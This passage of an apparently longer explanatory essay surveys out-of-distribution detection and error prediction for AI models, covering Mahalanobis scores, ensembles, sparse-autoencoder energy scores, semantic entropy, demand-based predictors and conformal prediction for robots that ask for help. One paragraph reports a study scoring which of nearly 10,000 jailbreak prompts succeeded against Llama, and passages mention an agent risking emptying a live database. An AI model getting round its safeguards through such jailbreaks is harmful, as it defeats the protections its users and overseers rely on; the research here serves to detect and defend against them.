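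M(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ.

The matrix Σ⁻¹ rescales each direction by its usual spread. A distance of 4 units from the average adds 4 to the score in a direction with a standard deviation of 2, but 64 in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.5. For the cat-and-dog classifier, an image gets a high score if its features are far from both the average cat and the average dog.

Another option is to train several networks on the same data with different random starting weights, and measure how much they disagree. With H for entropy, the score is

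disagreement(x) = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction).

If one network gives "dog" a probability of 95% and another gives it 5%, their average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each prediction has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, so the disagreement score is the difference, 0.71 bits. If both networks give "dog" 50%, their predictions are uncertain but identical, so the score is zero. Researchers call this score epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty from too little data rather than from ambiguity in the input.

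A more recent score uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, reasoned that unfamiliar inputs should need more features, or be harder to reconstruct from them. Given a token's activations x, the autoencoder computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Dz,

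where W, b and D are learned, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, z holds the strength of each feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The researchers combine the two signs of unfamiliarity in an "energy score",

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ z_i log[(1 − p_i) / p_i].

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the autoencoder's training data, and p_i is the share of training examples in which feature i is active. With natural logarithms, a feature active in 1% of examples adds about 4.6 to the score when its strength is 1, and a feature active in half of them adds nothing.

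To test the score, they needed to know which inputs were unfamiliar to the model. They trained a small model with 25 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple GPT-4-written stories that they expected to contain no typos. The model read text one character at a time, so a typo could not change how the text split into tokens. They then added typos to the text, at most one per word. When every word had a typo, nearly 30% more features were active in the sixth of the model's eight layers than with clean text.

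They also measured how well three scores could tell stories with typos from clean ones. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Score | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

When 20% of words had typos, the correlations between the three scores were all below 0.09 in absolute value. Two detectors built on different scores would therefore flag largely different stories, and it is hard to say which one measures a story's novelty. The scores agreed more when 80% of words had typos.

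In Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model, the same typos raised the average energy score from 771.8 on clean stories to 858.9 on stories with typos in 80% of words, but the scores of clean and corrupted stories overlapped more than in the small model. Suresh and colleagues attribute the greater overlap to Llama's larger and more varied training data, which probably already contained many typos.

### Why foreign inputs can get ordinary scores

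In their critique of detection methods, Li and colleagues argue that none of the usual scores measures whether an input came from a different distribution. They begin their case against likelihood with Bayes' rule. If p(x) is the density of the training distribution, the odds that x came from somewhere else are proportional to

p(x | other) / p(x).

This ratio can't be determined from p(x) alone. An input can be rare in the training distribution but even rarer everywhere else, and such an input is probably familiar.

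They illustrate this with single numbers instead of images. The familiar numbers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and the foreign ones a normal distribution with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector with an exact model of the familiar distribution flags numbers far from zero in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A detector with a badly wrong model that places the familiar numbers far to the left flags only the largest numbers. Its AUROC is about 0.92, because the foreign numbers tend to be larger.

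A better model of the training data can therefore be a worse detector. Li and colleagues also found this with features from ImageNet photographs. Each time they made a statistical model of those features fit less well, detection improved.

Densities also depend on the choice of coordinates. If one person records the brightness of a set of photographs on a linear scale and another uses a logarithmic scale, they can disagree about which photograph has the lowest density, although the ratio above stays the same. This objection applies to images and embeddings but not to perplexity, because a language model assigns each text a probability, not a density.

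Scores based on features have a different weakness. A classifier learns only the features that help with its task. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to tell dogs from cats, so their features overlapped almost entirely, and the Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

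To estimate the best any detector could do with a given set of features, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and foreign images. A real detector has no foreign images to train on. They tested the classifier with ImageNet as the familiar set and ImageNet-OOD, which contains other classes, as a difficult foreign set. Even with features from the largest DINOv2 model, which was trained on internet-scale image data, the AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect. They call this error irreducible. That may be slightly too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might find a difference that this one missed, but all the existing detectors they tried did worse.

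Part of the remaining gap comes from features that don't help distinguish foreign inputs. Keeping only the feature directions that best separated a particular foreign dataset raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by over 10 points on average. But the best directions for one foreign dataset worked poorly for others, so nobody can choose them without knowing what the foreign inputs will look like.

Scores based on the classifier's confidence also did badly. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with four such scores, including the largest softmax probability. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detector also accepted, on average, over 60% of foreign ones. The opposite mistake, rejecting familiar images, was also common. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label could be right, and the models were unsure about these photographs even though they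 came from the same collection as the training data.

The results for text are similar, but they also show why detecting that an input comes from a different dataset is the wrong goal. BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, was tested on sentence pairs from a different dataset, SNLI. At the same kind of threshold, the confidence scores classified over 95% of these pairs as familiar. But SNLI uses the same three labels as BART's training set, so the model may well have answered many of the pairs correctly, in which case there was no reason to reject them.

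Using disagreement between networks to measure novelty has a problem specific to large datasets. More training data leaves less uncertainty about what the parameters should be, so the networks disagree less. If disagreement were the right measure, a model with unlimited training data would have no out-of-distribution inputs. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier with uncertain weights on fixed features, and it got worse at detecting foreign images as its training set grew.

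It is less clear that this applies to whole networks. Two language models can predict the toy language of a's and b's perfectly and still respond differently to a prompt that the language does not allow. More strings from the language would not remove that disagreement. For web-scale models, the more immediate obstacle is the cost of training several of them.

Li and colleagues accept that broad pretraining generally improves detection, because a network that has seen more kinds of images learns more features for telling them apart. Miyai, Yu and colleagues had earlier found an important exception in *Can Pre-Trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (2023). They took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a final layer to sort images into the ten classes of CIFAR-10. One network had learned ImageNet from its labels, and another, MoCo v2, had learned from the images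 alone (self-supervised learning).

Both networks classified about 90% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, and both were fairly good at detecting foreign images that looked unlike ImageNet, with AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.88 on one such set. They differed much more on foreign images from ImageNet's held-out data, which closely resembled the images used in pretraining. The network trained with labels detected these with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.69 for MoCo v2. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, MoCo v2 did no better than chance.

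An image foreign to the task can be harder to detect when the network was pretrained on similar images. Miyai and colleagues think this happens because self-supervised learning spreads such images out, so some land among the task's own classes. They report a similar weakness in CLIP. For a model pretrained on much of the web, a large share of the inputs foreign to its task will resemble its pretraining data. Miyai and colleagues recommend comparing the pretrained features directly, without using the boundaries between the task's classes.

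### How many errors a perfect detector would catch

Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector, free of all these problems, by using the labels that record which dataset each image came from. They counted how many of the classifier's errors it would catch. In their terms, they asked whether rejecting everything outside D_ID, the in-distribution region, also rejects everything outside the model's scope.

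The researchers paired each of three familiar image collections with nine foreign sets. Three of the nine sets contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of ordinary test images, and three contained images with small changes designed to fool the classifier. They ran each pairing on two types of network, which made 54 tests.

For new classes, the perfect detector caught a median of less than 93% of the errors. When the foreign images were altered versions of familiar ones, it caught a smaller share and also rejected many correct answers.

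Even a figure like 93% is higher than anyone should expect in use, because it depends on how many foreign images the test contains. Suppose a classifier gets 6% of 10,000 familiar images wrong, and the test adds 10,000 foreign images from new classes, which it always gets wrong. A perfect detector, which flags every foreign image and no familiar ones, catches 10,000 of the 10,600 errors, or 94%. If the test adds only 500 foreign images, the same detector catches 500 of 1,100 errors, or 45%.

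Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors. Outside-the-Box, which flags an input if its features fall outside boxes drawn around the training examples' features, caught the largest share of errors but was not notably better than the others at detecting foreign inputs. A developer who chose a monitor by its score on a standard detection benchmark might therefore have passed over the one that catches the most errors.

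Outside-the-Box caught more errors when its boxes were drawn without the training images that the classifier itself got wrong. The average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, while the share of alarms that were correct stayed at about 68%. The gain is small. The excluded images come from the training set, so they are in-distribution by any definition, and treating them as unsafe makes sense only if the aim is to find errors.

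A language model can often answer a novel request correctly, which makes its errors even harder to detect from novelty scores. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, 500 of them novel. The model gets 20% of the novel requests wrong and 8% of the familiar ones.

| Requests | Number | Wrong answers | Right answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novel, all flagged | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| Familiar, none flagged | 9,500 | 760 | 8,740 |
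| Total | 10,000 | 860 | 9,140 |

A perfect novelty detector catches 100 of the 860 errors, or 12%, and also flags 400 requests that the model answered correctly. Flagging 500 requests at random would catch only about 43 errors. The detector's flags have an AUROC of 1 for novelty but only 0.54 for errors.

These numbers are invented, but the calculation works for any others. If π is the share of requests that are novel, and the error rates are a for novel requests and b for familiar ones, the detector catches

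πa / (πa + (1 − π)b)

of all errors. To catch at least half, πa must be at least (1 − π)b. With 5% novel requests, this means the model has to be wrong 19 times as often on novel requests as on familiar ones.

A classifier gets every input from a new class wrong, so it can meet that condition with an error rate of up to 5% on familiar inputs. A general-purpose model that is wrong on 8% of familiar requests can't meet it, because its error rate on novel requests would have to be over 150%.

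### Novelty and error in language models

Suresh and colleagues tested larger models on MMLU exam questions with typos added, leaving the instructions unchanged. Their results give some idea of how much novelty raises the error rate in practice.

| Model | Errors without typos | Errors with typos in 5% of words | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.3% | 49.0% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.9% | 25.2% | 1.4 |
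| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 8.7% | 13.6% | 1.6 |

These are large effects for such small changes, and most of GPT-5-thinking-nano's written reasoning suggested that it had noticed the typos. But the error ratios are far below 19. Even with typos in 75% of the words, GPT-4o mini made about 1.7 times as many errors as on the original questions.

The size of the effect also depends on the test. On a version of MMLU designed to avoid questions that models have seen in training, typos in 75% of words lowered Llama's accuracy from 53.7% to 46.3%. That is about half the drop on the original test with typos in only 5% of words. The drop may have been larger on the original test because Llama had memorised some of the questions, which inflated its score until typos made them harder to recall.

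As the share of words with typos grew, more features became active in Llama and its accuracy fell. A novelty score can therefore give a useful warning when text is corrupted, for example when a scanner or speech recogniser starts to malfunction. But this is a relationship between averages, and it does not show that, among questions with the same number of typos, Llama was more likely to get the high-scoring ones wrong.

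In Yauney and colleagues' tests of Pythia, too, closeness to the training corpus correlated with accuracy across languages but not across single inputs within a task. A score like this can flag a batch where the model makes many errors without showing which inputs it gets wrong.

Suresh and colleagues came closer to predicting which individual prompts make a model fail. They gave Llama 9,938 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model comply with requests it should refuse, and 46% succeeded. Because every prompt was a jailbreak, a score could not separate the successful ones from the rest just by recognizing jailbreaks. A detector based on the number of extra active features correctly classified 67% of the successful prompts and 68% of the unsuccessful ones, where guessing would get 50%. That would be useful in combination with other signals, but it is too weak to rely on alone.

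They also tried to make the model represent unfamiliar inputs more like familiar ones. They gave Llama reading-comprehension questions about passages that speech-recognition software had transcribed, with errors, from spoken versions. They then fine-tuned it so that its features on the faulty transcripts resembled its features on the original passages.

Accuracy on the transcripts rose from 49.5% to 58.3%, which Suresh and colleagues describe as nearly closing the gap to the original model's accuracy on clean text. But accuracy on the clean passages also rose, from 60.0% to 67.9%, so the gap between clean and faulty text shrank only from 10.5 points to 9.6. If the unusual features had caused most of the extra errors, correcting them should have closed much more of that gap. The fine-tuning seems to have helped mainly with something common to both kinds of text.

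Novelty scores should work better for a model deployed in a narrow field, because the model may be reliable within that field and poor outside it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to solve mathematics problems. MetaMath can do very badly on other subjects. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, it did a calculation with the number of states and answered 30.

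Detecting such questions from their text alone mostly failed. With school mathematics problems as the familiar set, the question's likelihood ratio had an AUROC of 0.05 for general yes-or-no questions and 0.11 for questions from a reading test, so it again usually rated the unfamiliar questions as more familiar than the mathematics problems. It worked well only for questions about everyday physical tasks, with an AUROC of 0.98. Zhang and colleagues point out that short questions contain little information.

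They got better results by letting MetaMath answer first and computing

S(a | q) = p_base(a | q) / p_tuned(a | q),

where q is the question and a is the answer. The AUROCs for the same three sets were 0.72, 0.69 and 0.99. These figures measure how well the score detects questions from outside mathematics, though, not how well it detects wrong answers.

The six examples that Zhang and colleagues print show that a novelty score can be high when a model answers well and low when it answers badly. The two highest scores belong to general questions that MetaMath answered appropriately, such as whether a cape and a cloak are the same. These scored −1.5 and −8.1 on a logarithmic scale. The three general questions it answered with nonsense scored between −46 and −76, and a mathematics problem it solved correctly scored −54. A threshold between −8.1 and −46 would therefore reject both good answers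 to general questions and accept all three bad ones.

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that a normal answer to a general question is more probable under the general model than under the one trained for mathematics. Answer length probably also contributes, because the two highest-scoring answers are by far the shortest, and a short answer has few tokens on which the two models can differ. Six examples are too few to show how common the pattern is.

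The score could still be useful for deciding which model should receive a question, as Zhang and colleagues suggest at the end of their paper. If a general model is available, the system can send it everything from outside mathematics. Flagging a question needlessly then does little harm, because the general model still answers it.

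## Estimating the chance of error directly

A service can estimate the probability that its model will make an error on each request without measuring how novel the request is. It can then get help from a person when that probability is too high.

### When to ask for help

What counts as too high depends on the costs. If p is the probability that the model's answer is wrong, and C_error is the cost of a wrong answer, then answering costs p · C_error on average. The service should therefore ask when

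p · C_error > C_ask,

where C_ask is the cost of asking. This assumes that the person always gets the answer right. If an error costs 100 and asking costs 10, the service should ask whenever p is above 10%.

In the example of 10,000 requests, the model got 20% of the 500 novel requests wrong and 8% of the others. If a service's only information is whether a request is novel, it should ask about all the novel ones and none of the rest.

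| Policy | Requests passed to a person | Errors left | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never ask | 0 | 860 | 86,000 |
| Ask about every novel request | 500 | 760 | 81,000 |
| Ask about everything | 10,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Use an error score with an AUROC of 0.79 | About 2,740 | About 290 | About 56,000 |
| Ask only when the model would be wrong | 860 | 0 | 8,600 |

An error score that is far from perfect saves about a third, compared with less than 6% for perfect novelty detection. The score's AUROC of 0.79 is realistic for short factual questions, as the tests below show. But the calculation also assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and that the score corresponding to p = 10% is known, which can't be determined from the AUROC.

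The rule also covers cases where an error is unlikely but very harmful. In the database example, there was a 0.2% chance that a session labelled as the practice copy was really the live database. If the harm of asking is set at 10, the agent should ask whenever the harm of wrongly emptying the database would exceed 5,000, which it probably would. But the agent can't learn from the request how harmful losing the orders would be or how often people mix up the names, so someone has to supply both numbers.

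### Signals that a name is familiar

Language models often make up an answer when asked about a person or film they have no facts about. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for an internal signal of this using sparse autoencoders, which Suresh and colleagues used to score typos. They asked Gemma 2, a family of small open models, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts right, and unknown if it got them all wrong.

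For each feature j in the autoencoder's dictionary, they computed

s_j = (share of unknown names that activate j) − (share of known names that activate j).

They then ranked the features by their lowest score across the four types of name and chose the top one, so that it would respond to unknown names in general and not just to unknown songs. This feature is active on the invented title "20 Angry Men" and the invented Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". A matching feature for known names is active on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". A novelty score based on embeddings would probably place each invented title very close to the real one.

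These features also influence what the model does. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature, the smallest chat model refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The unknown-name feature seems to work partly by reducing attention to the name in later parts of the network, which makes it harder to retrieve facts about the name.

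A model can recognise a singer and still get her birthplace wrong, so Ferrando and colleagues looked for a separate feature that distinguishes wrong answers from right ones when the model does answer. In a chat model with 2 billion parameters, the best feature, measured just before the answer begins, had an AUROC of 0.73. The same feature is active on ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

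The known-name signal can detect input novelty when the unfamiliar part is a name. It is of little use for a base-nine sum or a command to empty a database, and it would register a new combination of two famous things as familiar. Ferrando and colleagues warn that the signal may be specific to recalling facts. The signal also wouldn't help with a popular misconception about a famous person, because the name would register as known and the model would repeat the mistake.

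### Asking the model whether it is right

A simpler approach is to ask the model whether it knows. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma "Are you sure you know…?" with a name filled in, and it leaned towards "yes" even for names it had no facts about. Its internal features distinguished known from unknown names better than its answers did.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested a more careful version. The model answers a question several times, then judges whether its main answer is true or false. The prompt for this judgment contains all of the model's answers and up to 20 worked examples with the correct verdicts. The score is the probability the model gives to "true". Across five sets of questions and six open models from 2023, the average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.698. The method seemed to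 work better for larger models, so it may well do better with current ones.

In principle, this verdict can reflect any kind of novelty visible in the prompt, including an unusual number base, a difficult combination of skills or a database called "shop-live". But the same model produces both the answer and the verdict, so if it has learned a misconception, it will probably also judge the misconception to be true. When Claude Mythos 5 mistook a real network for a simulation, it would probably have reported high confidence if asked.

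### Comparing several answers

If a model answers the same question differently each time, most of those answers must be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues turned this into a score called semantic entropy. They sample ten answers and group them by meaning, putting two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A language model makes that judgement. The score is

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x),

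where the sum runs over the groups c, and P(c | x) is the share of probability that falls on answers with that meaning. Without the grouping, "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as a disagreement.

One of their examples is a question about which protein the drug sotorasib targets. A model sometimes names the right variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. If six of ten equally weighted answers named G12C and four named G12D, the semantic entropy would be 0.97 bits. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 3.3 bits if all ten differed.

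Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 on the same questions and models, compared with 0.691 for entropy without the grouping and 0.687 for a classifier trained on graded examples to predict errors from the model's internal activations. The researchers left out the passages that contained the answers because the models would otherwise have made too few mistakes to study. So the models had to answer mostly from memory, when one would expect a lot of arbitrary guessing.

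The method sometimes raises a false alarm. For a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave only the year and others gave the full date, and the method counted these as different meanings.

Errors that the model makes every time are a more serious problem, and Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not address them. For example, in the coded message about the spare key, the model favoured "mat" over the correct "bat" by 50 to 1, so the chance that ten independent answers would all be "mat" is (50/51)¹⁰, or about 82%. When that happens, the semantic entropy is zero even though the answer is wrong.

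Semantic entropy can therefore catch task novelty only if the model's answers vary between samples. Ten attempts at the base-nine sum will give different answers if the model makes occasional carrying errors, but they will all give 89 if it ignores the base. On new combinations, too, Zhao and colleagues' small models seemed to fall back on a sequence from training, and a model that does this every time will look certain. With the wrongly named database, the model would probably decide to run the command in all ten samples. An agent can at least compare several plans before it acts, though this multiplies the computation.

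### Predicting errors from what the task demands

Predicting errors before running a model would be useful, for example for choosing which model should get a question, but people are bad at it. In one test cited in Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues' 2025 preprint on general scales, people did only slightly better than chance at predicting which questions GPT-4 would get right.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, instead rate what each question requires. They wrote 18 rubrics for things like logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of natural science, each with levels from 0 to 5 and above. The levels are roughly logarithmic. At level 3, a group would need about 1,000 people for a 95% chance that at least one of them could answer the question. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks,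 and its ratings agreed well with those of a small panel of people.

A model's ability on each scale is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, requires levels 2 and 1 respectively, and the model got 90.5% of GSM8K right. It got only 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, where questions require levels around 4 or even 5.

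To get a probability for a single question, they trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on each model's record of right and wrong answers. Its inputs were the 18 ratings and an estimate of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with two predictors that used the question's text. One used the average of its word embeddings, and the other was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict success. The table gives average AUROCs over 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

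| Test questions | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the same tasks as the training questions | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| From benchmarks left out of training | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

The embedding predictor relies on the same surface features of the text as a novelty score, but it isn't one, because it learned from graded answers. On new benchmarks it was no better than guessing, and for GPT-4o its AUROC was 0.40, so it tended to rank the questions backwards. It is a weak competitor because an average of word embeddings ignores word order. The fine-tuned Llama is a fairer comparison because it reads the whole question, but it also did worse than the demand ratings on new tasks and benchmarks.

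These AUROCs are not directly comparable with the 0.790 for semantic entropy, which is an average of results within separate sets of questions, whereas Zhou and colleagues mixed benchmarks of very different difficulty. GPT-4o got 98.8% right on TimeDial, a temporal reasoning test, and 27.2% on ChemLLMBench, a chemistry test. A predictor can do quite well on such a mixture just by distinguishing questions from the harder benchmarks from those in the easier ones.

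A predictor based on demand ratings learns from graded answers, so unlike a comparison of answers, it can catch errors that a model makes confidently and consistently, provided the record contains enough similar errors. The ratings can also reflect an unusual rule in the prompt or a question that requires several skills at once. One of the scales, atypicality, rates how unusual a question is, because the model may have memorised similar questions.

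But the ratings describe the question, not the situation in which the model works. A predictor trained on GPT-5.4's early failures in Brainfuck would have been badly wrong once the model had better tools, so changing the tools or permissions may require a new record. A hidden change, such as a wrong database name, would leave every rating the same.

### A robot with a guaranteed success rate

Most of these methods produce a score, and someone still has to choose the threshold above which the service asks for help. Conformal prediction offers a way to choose it with a statistical guarantee. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied conformal prediction to robots that follow instructions in ordinary language.

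Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. A language model lists four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability.

To set the threshold, the researchers collect N scenarios and label the right option in each. The score for scenario i is

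κ_i = 1 − f(x_i, y_i),

where f(x_i, y_i) is the probability the model gave to the right option y_i. If the acceptable failure rate is ε, they sort the scores and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it q. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

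With 400 scenarios and a failure rate of 10%, q is the 361st smallest score. If q is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 20%. It will ask when the plastic bowl gets 55% and the metal one 35%, but go ahead when the plastic bowl gets 90%.

The guarantee requires the new scenario to be exchangeable with the 400 old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 401 scenarios is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution, which Ren and colleagues assume, satisfy this. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest 361 is at least 361/401, or just over 90%, and in those cases the robot keeps the right option. As long as the person chooses correctly, the robot succeeds at least 90% of the time.

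This argument doesn't depend on the model's probabilities being accurate. If they are inaccurate, the robot keeps more options and asks for help more often. In experiments, Ren and colleagues achieved their target success rates with 10–24% less help than the methods they compared against. *LBAP* (2024) builds on this work by adding an estimate of whether an action is feasible, to bring the model's confidence closer to its real chance of success.

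In tasks with several steps, what the robot does now affects what it sees next, so Ren and colleagues treat each whole sequence of steps as one case and score it by the lowest probability the model gave the right option at any step.

The 90% is an average over all scenarios, so the robot can meet its target even if it always fails in a small group of them. For example, 5% of scenarios might involve an unusual object for which the model confidently chooses the wrong action every time. The guarantee also counts a fire in the microwave and fetching the wrong cup as equal failures. To account for the difference, the deferral rule would have to include how harmful each failure is.

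### Moving an estimator to new cases

Because the guarantee requires exchangeability, it still depends on what counts as in-distribution. If the robot moves from homes to restaurant kitchens, its new scenarios no longer come from the same distribution as the 400 it was calibrated on, and the guarantee no longer holds as stated. The success rate can fall by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, so if that distance is 0.2, a 90% guarantee becomes a 70% guarantee. In practice, nobody knows the distance in advance. It depends on the right answers as well as the inputs, so a household that changes its rules about which bowls to use can break the guarantee without changing anything the robot observes.

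The reference distribution is at least much easier to state here than for a web-scale corpus. It is the source of 400 scenarios that an engineer can list and inspect, and it doesn't depend on the language model's pretraining data. The engineer can also collect scenarios from restaurants and calibrate again.

Every other estimator depends on some set of cases too. The classifier that Farquhar and colleagues trained on internal activations did worse when the test questions came from a different dataset than the training questions. Semantic entropy needs no training, and its AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the three families of models they tested. But a service still has to work out which entropy value corresponds to a 10% chance of error, and that value could easily differ between trivia and legal questions.

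The demand ratings worked best on new benchmarks in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, but they too got worse. The average gap between the predicted probability of success and the actual success rate rose from about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks to 4 on new benchmarks. A gap of that size matters when the threshold is 10%, because a request with a 12% chance of error might be estimated at 8%.

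The loss also varied by model. GPT-4o's AUROC fell from 0.882 on familiar tasks to 0.826 on new benchmarks, while the AUROC for o1, which reasons before it answers, fell from 0.853 to 0.710. Zhou and colleagues think this is mainly because the benchmarks require such different things and because very few of the questions are hard enough to show where the best models fail. They expect a wider range of questions would fix much of the problem. That seems plausible, but the frontier models of 2026 are far stronger than o1, so the questions would have to be much harder. The study also didn't cover robots or models that work with images, and going from one written test to another is probably a smaller change than going from written tests to a live database.

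The safest approach is to calibrate on a graded sample of the service's own requests. A modest sample is enough for ordinary requests. If the model is wrong about 8% of the time, 400 graded requests will give that rate to within about 3 percentage points. But if 5% of requests are novel, only about 20 of those 400 will be. If the model's true error rate on novel requests is 20%, the estimate could easily fall anywhere between 2% and 38%, which is too wide to show whether the service should ask for help.

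A novelty score can help here if it compares each request with the graded sample. A high score would mean that the service has few graded examples like the request and should trust its estimate of p less, not that the model is likely to be wrong. The service could then grade more requests of that kind, and ask a person about them in the meantime if an error would be serious.
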